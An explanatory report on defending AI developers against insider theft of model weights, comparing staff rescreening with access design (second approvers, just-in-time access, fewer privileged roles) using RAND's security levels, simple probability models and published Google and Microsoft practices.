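# Access Design and Staff Rescreening as Defences Against Insider Theft at AI Developers

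## Who can reach model weights, and two ways to limit the risk

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns during training and that determine how it behaves. They are stored on servers as very large files. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private because anyone who copies the files can run the model. An insider is an employee, contractor or member of a supplier's staff who misuses authorized access, or whom someone else forces to misuse it. Insiders don't have to break in from outside, as most would-be thieves do.

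Developers can guard against insiders in two ways. Rescreening means repeating background checks on current staff. Access design uses engineering and procedure to limit what any one person can do, whatever that person intends. Both draw on the same security budget.

### What a thief gets

Stealing model weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than copying or running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are for 2023 models. A thief still needs computers and some knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), though RAND thinks the weights might reveal the architecture.

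*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives a fuller account from Nevo, the study's first author. Developers monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Nevo argued that theft defeats both safeguards, because the thief can run the model on machines the developer can't monitor and retrain it until it stops refusing. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation comes out, Nevo answered that it partly does for a rival country, though the theft might still save years of work. Nevo added that a newer model doesn't make the stolen one less useful to someone who wants to do something terrible with it.

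Model weights run to terabytes, and their size helps the developer protect them. Nobody can memorise them, so a thief has to copy them over a network or onto a storage device, and the developer can monitor and restrict both. Controls on weights do little to protect the model's architecture, which an engineer can remember.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one leading model, arguably two, that leaked permanently, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral. The lack of documented thefts is also limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The insider cases that have become public mostly involve documents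 and code, though a recent one involved conversations. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that US federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

### Whose work touches the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of work that need direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Training engineers run the jobs that produce the weights and save copies along the way. Inference engineers load finished weights onto the machines that answer customers' requests. Researchers fine-tune a trained model by training it further, or use mechanistic interpretability to study how it works internally. RAND observes that popular debugging and interpretability software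 gives its users the full weights, so a researcher studying one part of a model may hold all the weights a thief would want.

System administrators may never open a weight file, but they set permissions, manage storage and look after encryption keys. RAND therefore puts any code or configuration that affects the system's security in the same sensitive category as the weights. Outside the company, cloud providers' staff and data-centre technicians can physically reach the machines, as can cleaners and maintenance crews. Encryption alone does not stop them, because someone with one-time access can attach a device that records passwords or keys when a legitimate user next logs in. A *privileged role* is any role whose permissions let its holder read or copy weights, or change the controls on them.

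Experts disagree about how many people should have access to model weights. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. It is also hard to count how many people have access now. Five people cited by AsiaOne said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in a single repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and that the main one does not contain the weights. These accounts can both be true, since far more people may be able to read a company's code than to copy its models.

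### Four kinds of insider

Some insiders take the job in order to steal. In what RAND calls candidate placement, an intelligence service trains people to become strong applicants, often before it has picked a target, since many employers look for similar qualifications. Remote work has opened an easier route. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes operatives who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs, and who sometimes run "laptop farms", collections of company-issued machines that make distant workers look local.

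Other employees are honest when they join and become disloyal later. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, claimed he did it purely for money, though people who knew him suspected he had other motives. Recruiters can also exploit grievances and ideology, and RAND stresses that they need not reveal who they are. If an employee believes that the company should be more open, or that AI progress should slow down, a recruiter can appeal to that belief, and the employee may hand over a file thinking it serves a good cause.

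A coerced insider acts under threat, without any such conviction. The threat may be against relatives. RAND cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. An extortionist may also create leverage by talking someone into a small favour, such as copying one harmless-looking file, and then threatening to expose it.

Attackers can also get in through an honest employee, by stealing a password or taking over a laptop so that the company's systems treat them as that employee. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password-manager company, began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Under a strict definition this employee is not an insider, but the case belongs with the others because, as RAND notes, measures against insiders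 also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them. Developers define insiders differently, and Anthropic has published its definitions of the insiders it guards against.

### Checking people and limiting access

Employers rescreen staff to learn who has become untrustworthy since being hired. They recheck things such as criminal records, finances and outside employment, either at fixed intervals or after a trigger such as a promotion into a privileged role. *Continuous vetting* replaces these occasional checks with automated, ongoing checks of records about people who hold access.

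How much rescreening can find depends on the kind of insider. Someone who betrays the developer for money may leave traces in a bank account. A planted agent has prepared for such checks, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that conventional background checks and identity verification may not stop infiltrators backed by a capable state. A coerced employee may have had a clean record a month ago and has a strong reason to hide the coercion. If an intruder has stolen an honest employee's account, checking the employee will not reveal the intruder.

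With access design, a company accepts that it will misjudge some people, such as an engineer who decides to copy a model, and tries to limit the harm they can do.

With *standing access*, an engineer always has permission, whether or not a task needs it, and can start copying weights at any time. *Just-in-time access* grants permission only for a stated task and ends it automatically after a set time, so an engineer who wants to steal weights must first record a false reason. *Multi-party authorization*, also called dual authorization or two-person control, blocks a sensitive action until at least one other person approves it. *Segregation of duties* divides a process among several people, so that no one person can copy weights, record the copying and check the record. *Zero trust* is the doctrine that being on the company's network is no reason to grant access. Software checks identity,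 device and context at each request, so a command from an unfamiliar laptop may fail even with the right password.

Other measures limit what the engineer can reach. A *mediated interface* lets researchers run or study a model without being able to copy its weights; they send in text or an experiment and get results back. *Confidential computing* uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's own operators during processing. An *egress limit* caps how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. RAND gives the example of a research environment that lets out less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take more than a century. A compressed copy would take less time and may work nearly as well. If the engineer resigns, *offboarding* withdraws the accounts, devices, keys and open sessions that would otherwise still work.

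Somebody still has to approve requests, write the access software and hold the keys. *Residual trust* is the trust a company still places in particular people once all the controls are in force.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

The study also introduced the terms that developers and policymakers now use to discuss weight security. Nevo and five co-authors interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

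| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds against misuse of access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege for each role; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks | Weights on servers only; hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Caps on people with access; mediated interfaces; two approvers for sensitive code; screening every six months |
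| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND does not include insiders in its threat model until SL3, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still have little defence against its own staff. At SL3, RAND calls for both regular rescreening and limits on access. Employees with access to weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an output-limited interface, at most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most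 20 may make copies. Nobody keeps access permanently.

RAND offers these levels and measures as a tool for calibration and does not intend them as a standard. Its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most to security, so a developer has a long list and little guidance on what to adopt first.

A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to turn the top level into a specification. According to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group is part of a non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology, and is led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. It brings together people from AI companies, government, data-centre operators and chip makers, and wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. Thiergart and five co-authors released version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026 as a preliminary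 draft and expect significant changes. They limit it to measures that take years to prepare and write it as a supplement to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

Thiergart and colleagues also call for both approaches. They require two people to authorize critical operations on weights, and one of them must come from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. Staff must be rescreened every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest, and again when they move to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises an alarm. These intervals are longer than RAND's six months, which is odd given that the draft addresses a far stronger adversary. RAND gives no calculation for its figure, and Thiergart and colleagues leave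 the details of theirs to a separate framework document.

They write that dual authorization, which requires a second approver, is particularly important because vetting by private companies has limits against sophisticated adversaries. This part of the access design is therefore meant to compensate for weaknesses in screening. The first open question they list is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 without government help.

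### What a comparison has to measure

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much each approach lowers the chance or size of a theft for each unit of money, staff time and delay. The chance is the probability that any insider gets weights out in a given period, such as a year. The size is how much gets out, which could be a fragment of a model, one whole model, or all of the company's weights. An egress limit can reduce the size of a theft already under way, while rescreening mainly reduces the chance of theft by removing people before they act.

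Rescreening and access design also burden a developer in different ways. Rescreening costs more as the number of people and the frequency of checks increase. Access design takes engineers away from other work to build the controls, and then takes a little time from everyone who has to request or approve something. Building the controls can take many engineers. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. Executives may mind delay most. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Among the measures at RAND's two highest levels, the experts argued most over those they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture.

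A developer also cannot estimate the costs of the two approaches entirely separately. Each person who gives up a privileged role is one fewer to rescreen at the strictest tier, and a second approver adds less protection if nobody has screened that approver.

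## What probability models say about screening, fewer roles and second approvers

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles for computers that many people share, and two of them apply directly to insiders. *Least privilege* means that each user and each program has only the permissions that the job requires. *Separation of privilege* means that a lock needs two keys. Different people can hold the keys, so a thief who deceives or corrupts one keyholder still can't open the lock. The paper also defines a *prescript*, a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether they need it. For example, a company might ask engineers for a reason before they open the model weights.

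In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared military computer security, which mostly protects secrets, with commercial security, which mostly stops people from falsifying records. In their model, staff can change important data only through approved programs, and no one can carry out every step of a transaction alone. One employee orders goods, another records the delivery and another authorizes the payment, so anyone who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived needs accomplices. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees who collude can defeat this rule, and suggested picking the people for each operation at random so that conspirators could end up together only by luck.

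A company can separate ordering from approval without deciding in advance who does each. In a reply to Clark and Wilson, Nash and Poland described a *dynamic* separation of duty, in which the same person may do either step but never both on the same transaction. They reported that businesses use such rules and can run them efficiently. An AI developer could let any authorized engineer approve a colleague's request to copy weights while blocking engineers from approving their own.

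Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls least privilege the first line of defence for weights, because so many teams work on a large model that many people end up with access. A developer can't tell from such principles alone how much safety each step adds, or how it compares with rescreening the same people, but simple arithmetic helps with both questions.

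### A model with four numbers

If N people can copy the weights, and each has probability p of trying to steal them in a given year, the expected number of attempts per year is N × p. If screening catches a share s of the thieves before they act, the expected number falls to N × p × (1 − s). If instead every copy needs a second approver, who approves a bad request with probability q, an expected N × p × q attempts per year get past the approver.

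This example uses illustrative values for a company: N = 200, p = 1/2,000, s = 30 percent and q = 20 percent. Nobody has measured them at an AI developer.

| Measures in force | Calculation | Expected attempts that get through, per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 1/2,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| Screening only | 200 × 1/2,000 × 0.7 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Second approver only | 200 × 1/2,000 × 0.2 | 0.02 | 18% |
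| Roles cut to 20 | 20 × 1/2,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Roles cut to 20, second approver | 20 × 1/2,000 × 0.2 | 0.002 | 2% |
| All three | 20 × 1/2,000 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.0014 | 1.4% |

The last column matters because a yearly figure of 0.1 sounds small, yet it means that the company in the example, with no controls, has a better than even chance of at least one attempt within a decade. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, likewise argues in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that a betrayal that is unlikely on any given day becomes likely over a long enough period.

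The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N in one year and 1 − (1 − p)^(10 × N) over ten years. Grimes uses the same yearly formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* to work out how long a conspiracy could stay secret, with p as the chance that a conspirator gives it away.

Grimes's earlier paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, also offers a rough check on p by estimating it from three real secrets that came out. The lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, comes from PRISM, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme that may have involved up to 30,000 people. The highest, about 1 in 4,000, comes from a scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI involving up to 500 people. The illustrative 1 in 2,000 is twice the highest rate and about 120 times the lowest. None of the three cases is a theft of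 weights, and leaks can be accidental. Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, which pushes the estimates up, but also counted everyone who might have known, which pushes them down. Developers can't get a much better estimate from their own industry's record, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights.

The ranking of the measures doesn't depend on p. If p were a hundred times smaller, every figure in the yearly column would be a hundred times smaller, but cutting roles from 200 to 20 would still remove 90 percent of the expected attempts. Screening would have to catch 90 percent of thieves in time to match that, and 98 percent to match the cut and the second approver together.

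The ranking depends on how many roles the company cuts. A company that can only reduce its 200 roles to 150 removes 25 percent of expected attempts, which is less than screening removes in the example. Cutting to 20 is drastic, but it matches RAND's SL3 limit on how many people may copy weights.

The measures also overlap. Screening all 200 people prevents 0.03 attempts a year if the company has done nothing else. Once it has cut the roles to 20 and added an approver, screening the 20 people who hold them prevents only 0.0006. Screening still removes 30 percent of the remaining risk, but that risk is much smaller. Likewise, a company that has already screened its staff gains a little less from every later control.

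Screening misses intruders on stolen accounts, so if they made a third of the 0.1 attempts, it would leave 0.08 rather than 0.07. The estimate for cutting roles also omits some risk, because the 180 people who lose permission to copy weights still work at the company. Some may find a way round the controls, perhaps through a borrowed login or a badly configured server. If one in ten of those who try succeeds, that adds 180 × 1/2,000 × 0.1, or 0.009 thefts a year, which is more than four times the 0.002 that gets past the second approver. A company in this position would gain more by closing those routes than by adding a third approver.

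### Colluding, careless and deceived approvers

Conspiracy between two people, a common objection to a two-person rule, would rarely arise by chance in the model. Twenty people form 190 possible pairs. If each person has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of turning dishonest in a given year, the chance that both members of at least one pair do so is about 190 × (1/2,000)², or 0.00005, which is about once in 20,000 years.

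Even then, the two dishonest people would have to find each other, and asking the wrong colleague would expose the plot. If the system picks the approver at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested, a dishonest request reaches a dishonest approver about 0.000005 times a year, a tenth as often.

In the example, 0.002 bad requests a year get past the approver, about 40 times the chance of two dishonest people turning up in the same year. Nearly all of these must be approved by honest people who didn't check properly or who believed a false story. Rescreening to catch dishonest approvers would therefore barely reduce the figure, though showing approvers exactly what data would move, and where to, might reduce it a good deal.

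Deliberate recruitment breaks the assumption of independence. A thief who already has one insider may look for another, and friends may share a grievance. If a thief recruited the approver in 5 percent of attempts, that alone would allow 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, thefts a year. This is ten times the figure for chance collusion, but only a quarter of the 0.002 total.

### Why rare thieves are hard to screen for

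A company could raise the 30 percent assumed for screening by making its checks more sensitive, but it would then wrongly suspect many more honest people. When very few people are guilty, even a good test flags mostly innocent ones, which is known as the *base-rate problem*.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, take a polygraph test. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The test in the example has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The examiners can choose how readily the test fails people.

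| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the sensitive setting, about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the strict setting, 8 of the 10 spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly.

The same test would do worse at the company in the example, where would-be thieves are half as common as the committee's spies. If the company tested all 200 people every year at the sensitive setting, about 32 loyal employees would fail each time and the test would catch a thief about once in twelve years, which is about 400 false alarms for each thief caught. At the strict setting, fewer than one loyal employee a year would fail, but four out of five thieves would pass.

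Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. The committee drew on 57 studies, all of which tested whether people lied about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. An examiner screening staff must ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and the committee concluded that polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate for screening. It also worried that trained spies could learn to control their responses. AI developers that rescreen staff would more likely check financial, criminal and employment records, which would produce different errors from a polygraph. But any check with a similar false-alarm rate has the same problem as long as thieves are this rare.

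Doctors handle the problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It advised that if agencies use polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for acting against the employee. It thought combining several screening methods was promising in theory, but found no serious research on it. A developer could follow this advice by pausing someone's access to weights during an inquiry, which would harm an honest engineer far less than dismissal.

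Having fewer privileged roles makes those inquiries more practical. With 20 people to test, about three loyal employees would fail each year at the sensitive setting, and a small security team could investigate each case properly. The US Department of Energy similarly cut its polygraph coverage from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

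Screening can also work without catching anyone. The committee thought that polygraphs probably deter some spies and draw confessions from others, because people believe the machine works. Deterrence lowers p in the model, so the 30 percent figure understates the benefit of screening that deters thieves. But the committee also warned that managers who trust a test too much may relax their other precautions.

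Approvers, like screeners, face a base-rate problem. If 20 engineers each make five requests a week, approvers see 5,200 requests a year. With 0.01 attempts a year, about one request in 520,000 is a theft, so an approver could spend an entire career without seeing one. But false alarms do much less harm here, because an engineer whose honest request is refused can explain it and ask again, whereas an employee who wrongly fails a screening may lose a job. Approvers can therefore be suspicious far more often than screeners can, provided they keep paying attention. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

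### If thieves concentrate on the people who remain

So far p has stayed the same when N falls, as if people turned dishonest at a fixed rate. That may be roughly right for an employee with a private grievance, but it is wrong for an intelligence service. If 180 people lose access, a service that wants a model's weights will concentrate on the 20 who still have access. For this reason *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes the insider problem, in its simplest form, as a game between two players. It also criticises an earlier game model for assuming that attacker and defender fully know each other's beliefs and preferences, which they rarely do.

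To cancel the benefit of cutting roles from 200 to 20, p would have to rise tenfold, to 1 in 200. Whether it could rise that far depends on where the attempts come from. Suppose half of the original 0.1 attempts come from employees acting on their own and half from recruiters who keep approaching people until one agrees. The cut reduces the first half from 0.05 to 0.005 but leaves the recruiters' half at 0.05, for a total of 0.055. It therefore removes 45 percent of attempts instead of 90, which is still more than the 30 percent that screening removes. If every attempt came from such recruiters, cutting roles would achieve nothing in this model, and screening would do better.

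A recruiter is less likely to succeed when fewer employees have access. Suppose one employee in a hundred would accept a bribe. A pool of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one such person, while a pool of 20 has only an 18 percent chance. A recruiter who approaches all 20 will therefore usually fail, and anyone who refuses may report the approach. Coercion weakens this argument, because a threat to someone's family may work on people who would never take a bribe.

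Second approval remains more effective against recruiters. With the recruiters' share included, an approver who passes 20 percent of bad requests reduces the risk from 0.055 to 0.011. Recruiters will also respond to this by trying to recruit the approver. If the insider can choose who approves, they need one more accomplice. If the system chooses at random among the other 19 people, a single accomplice has about a 5 percent chance of getting any one request. Repeated requests improve those odds, so the company would also need to watch for people who keep withdrawing and resubmitting them.

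This matters because, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes, even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The simple model fits a disgruntled engineer much better than it fits a state, so a developer worried mainly about states should expect less from cutting roles than the table suggests.

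### When more guards make things worse

Another objection is that the people who enforce a control may themselves be a danger. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out three ways Sagan thought this could happen. First, an added part can bring down the whole system, which engineers call a *common-mode* failure. An aircraft with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire, and one fire can destroy the plane. A guard who secretly works for the attackers can likewise defeat the whole security system. Second, people may make less effort when they know that others are also watching, which Sagan called social shirking. Third, managers who feel safer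 may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

Sagan's worry about guards has some support. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument by simulation. The model multiplies the number of guards by the chance that each is an infiltrator, much like N × p, and lets that chance rise when the force outgrows management's capacity to control it. Security improved as the force grew, then fell before reaching the target. Shirking made the decline worse, while overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself. The decline depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to control guards stays constant as their number grows. An organization that expanded its vetting along with its guard force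 might see no decline.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance but disputed how much. Sagan had assumed, for illustration, that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which brings it to zero with six guards. Bunn found it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95, and showed that this changes the result dramatically.

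The same assumptions can apply to approvers. Suppose a lone approver catches 75 percent of bad requests, and a bad request gets through only if every approver misses it. The table shows the share of bad requests that get through.

| Approvers | Sagan's assumption (minus 15 points each) | Bunn's, multiplying by 0.85 | Bunn's, multiplying by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 8% |
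| 3 | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 6 | 100% | 9% | 1% |

Two approvers catch more than one does under all three assumptions, but whether a third is worth having depends on the assumption. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right for guards. In the transcript of a 2017 panel from CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan recalls that their exchange made both men realise how little good empirical work on insiders there was.

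The table also assumes that approvers make mistakes independently. If 10 percent of bad requests are convincing enough to fool anyone, at least 10 percent will get through however many people review them. Two approvers who read the same forged ticket, or who rely on the same compromised system to identify the requester, give less protection than multiplying their error rates would imply. A second approver from another team who confirms the request by phone is more likely to notice something the first one missed.

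A guard may be able to open a door alone, whereas an approver can only agree to somebody else's request. If the 20 people with access approve one another's requests, the two-person rule adds no new insiders and N stays the same. Approvers do add risk if they can also act alone. Suppose the company hires ten security staff as approvers and lets each of them override the system alone in an emergency. They add 10 × 1/2,000, or 0.005 expected attempts a year, none of which needs anyone's approval. The total rises from 0.002 to 0.007, and the new approvers account for most of it.

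Bunn also warned that when many sites compete for guards, managers may shorten background checks, which raises the chance of hiring an insider. But he noted that a site with too few people can't always have two of them present for critical tasks. An AI developer that cuts its privileged roles to three or four could have the same trouble during a holiday or a night-time outage, and might let one person act alone.

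Honest staff can also work under only so many rules. Kepner, Gadepally and Michaleas (2014), in *Percolation Model of Insider Threats to Assess the Optimum Number of Rules*, simulated a workplace in which each rule reduces the freedom of honest employees and insiders alike. Too few rules leave insiders plenty of room, while too many take away the freedom honest employees need to do their jobs. They call it a toy model, and a company can't use it to decide how many rules to have. But it accounts for honest employees' need to do their work, which N × p × q leaves out, so by that formula alone the safest number of people with access to the weights is zero.

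A developer could get a usable estimate of q within months by having outsiders submit fake bad requests to approvers, some clumsy and some clever, and counting how many get through. Bunn proposed learning about guards in a similar way, from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already ran, and wanted independent teams to design them because guards would be reluctant to look for their own slackness. The share of thieves that rescreening catches is much harder to measure, because a company would need to know about the thieves it missed.

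## How approvals, temporary access and zero trust limit one person

A company can test its approvers with fake requests only if every real request has to go through an approver. Google and Microsoft have described systems that limit access to the machines behind their products. Most parts of these systems would also work for protecting model weights, though neither company wrote about that use.

An engineer might want to copy a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from the training cluster to another cluster for safety tests. If the tests only need the model's answers, a mediated interface would make the copy unnecessary. If they need the weights, a well-designed system takes the request through six steps: an identity and device check, a stated reason, a second person's approval, a short-lived credential, a logged session and automatic expiry.

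### From sign-in to expiry

The engineer signs in with a hardware security key, while software checks that the laptop belongs to the company and has its security updates. These checks stop a thief who has only a stolen password, and an employee who tries to work from a home computer. They don't stop the engineer, who is the person they claim to be, or malicious software already running on the approved laptop.

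That software may also be on the approver's laptop. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out that everyone involved in an approval often uses the same kind of company-managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. Giving people a second, better-protected computer proved expensive and hard to maintain. They suggest that the person making a very risky request should also confirm it on a hardened phone, which they call *three-factor authorization*. This protects against an attacker who controls the office computers, but not against a dishonest engineer, who will confirm the request.

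Next, the engineer gives a reason. A free-text reason is hard to check, so Barrett and colleagues recommend a *structured justification*, such as a ticket number that software can look up. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, for example, software can check that this customer opened the case. For a checkpoint, the ticket could name the model, the test and the destination, and the system could block copying of any other model. This stops engineers from browsing through weights out of curiosity. But a thief who can open tickets can invent a test, and a thief whose job includes real tests can wait for the next one.

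The third step is approval. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk on Google's production systems, describes engineers sending commands to a *safe proxy* instead of running them directly. The proxy is a program that runs a limited set of commands on other people's behalf. When it receives a command, it sends a request to an approval service, which notifies the people who may approve it. The proxy waits until one of them has reviewed and approved the request, then runs the command.

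Requiring a second person's approval stops an engineer acting alone, or an intruder who has taken over only one account. An approver can judge a specific request, such as one to copy checkpoint 41 to the safety cluster, but can't tell what an engineer will do with a day's administrator access to the storage system. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer approvals for small, specific actions.

They also warn that social pressure may make an engineer reluctant to refuse a manager, or a senior colleague standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. Both remedies work after the fact, which is too late if a checkpoint has already been copied, though they might deter a senior thief.

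After approval, the engineer gets a short-lived credential, a digital pass that the storage system accepts for a limited time. In a description of its production controls (last updated June 2024), Google says temporary membership of a privileged role typically lasts less than a day. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes a stricter version, in which approval lets an engineer run one specific command once.

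A two-terabyte checkpoint of model weights takes about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, so an engineer with an eight-hour pass could copy it about 18 times. A time limit therefore protects against someone who steals the pass after it expires, but hardly at all against the engineer who requested it. To limit the engineer, the pass must work for only one file and one destination.

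The system records the copy while it runs. Google keeps complete transcripts when engineers get emergency *shell access*, which lets them run almost any command on a machine. It also feeds commands into software that looks for malicious behaviour, but says this detection is reactive and that people can evade it. Barrett and colleagues write that a knowledgeable insider can trivially bypass many tools that record sessions. A log of exact actions, such as which file went where, is much more useful than a record that someone opened a session.

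Somebody also has to review the access log. At Google, team members review one another's emergency access because they know the work well enough to notice when a colleague repeatedly opens something unnecessary. A central security team looks for attacks that spread across several teams, which no single team would notice. Teammates may also be friends, so a developer worried about insiders would want both kinds of review.

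Finally, the permission expires, so old permissions don't pile up, and an intruder who takes over the engineer's account next month can't use it. But the copy is still on the safety cluster. Unless the system also deletes it, or the safety cluster is as well protected as the training cluster, each approved request leaves the developer with another, less protected copy to guard.

### Finding and removing privileged roles

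These steps don't help if people can reach the weights some other way. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company always be able to say who has access to a given piece of data. That is hard because permissions can be indirect. Each job in Google's production environment runs under a *production role*, and Google explains that members of the role can read, change or delete its data and run code with its authority. At an AI developer, an engineer who isn't on the list of people allowed to copy weights might still copy them by joining the role that runs the training job, or by changing the job's code.

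Programs can also have too much access. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) describes how Microsoft dealt with applications that could read customers' content without showing which user they were acting for. Engineers reviewed every Microsoft 365 application and its connections to other services, retired the old sign-in methods that allowed such access, and enforced new ones. They often had to rebuild part of the system. For instance, an application that needed only a few specific SharePoint sites lost its permission to read every site. More than 200 engineers worked on the project, which removed more than 1,000 cases of excessive access. Kannan doesn't say how long it took.

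An AI developer has fewer products but may well have similar programs. For example, a tool that graphs training progress may have permission to read the whole storage system because that was the quickest way to set it up. Anyone who controls the tool could then read the weights.

Removing people's access takes longer, because they usually have it for a reason. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a conference talk, notes that engineers commonly work on live systems every day, even at companies with strong security programmes. If a company removes their access without giving them another way to do that work, they will ask for exceptions.

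Beekley and Bird, two Google engineers who keep security services running, describe how their team handles this. It has four ways to change a live system and must use the first one that works:

1. Software makes the change automatically.
2. A person makes it through a tool that allows only certain steps.
3. A person runs a specific command after a colleague approves it.
4. In an emergency, a person bypasses all of this, and a security team asks why afterwards.

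When someone has to use a method lower on the list, the team considers building a tool so that it won't happen again. It doesn't always build one. For example, the team still replaces a few sets of credentials manually, with a second approver, because automating the task would have saved only a couple of hours a year. A developer could apply the same reasoning to model weights. Frequent copies, such as moving each finished model to the machines that serve customers, justify an automated tool, while an unusual export can stay manual and require two people.

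### From standing to temporary access

Once a company knows who needs a role, it can grant the role temporarily instead of permanently. Google calls people who may need a privileged role *eligible members*. They have none of the role's permissions until they request temporary membership, give a business reason and get another person's approval. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends the same pattern for all the systems used to develop and run advanced AI models.

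People eligible for temporary access still count as potential thieves, so replacing standing access for 200 people with eligibility for the same 200 doesn't change N in the earlier probability model. The switch helps because each of them now needs an approver. To get the benefit of cutting roles, a developer also has to shorten the list of eligible people.

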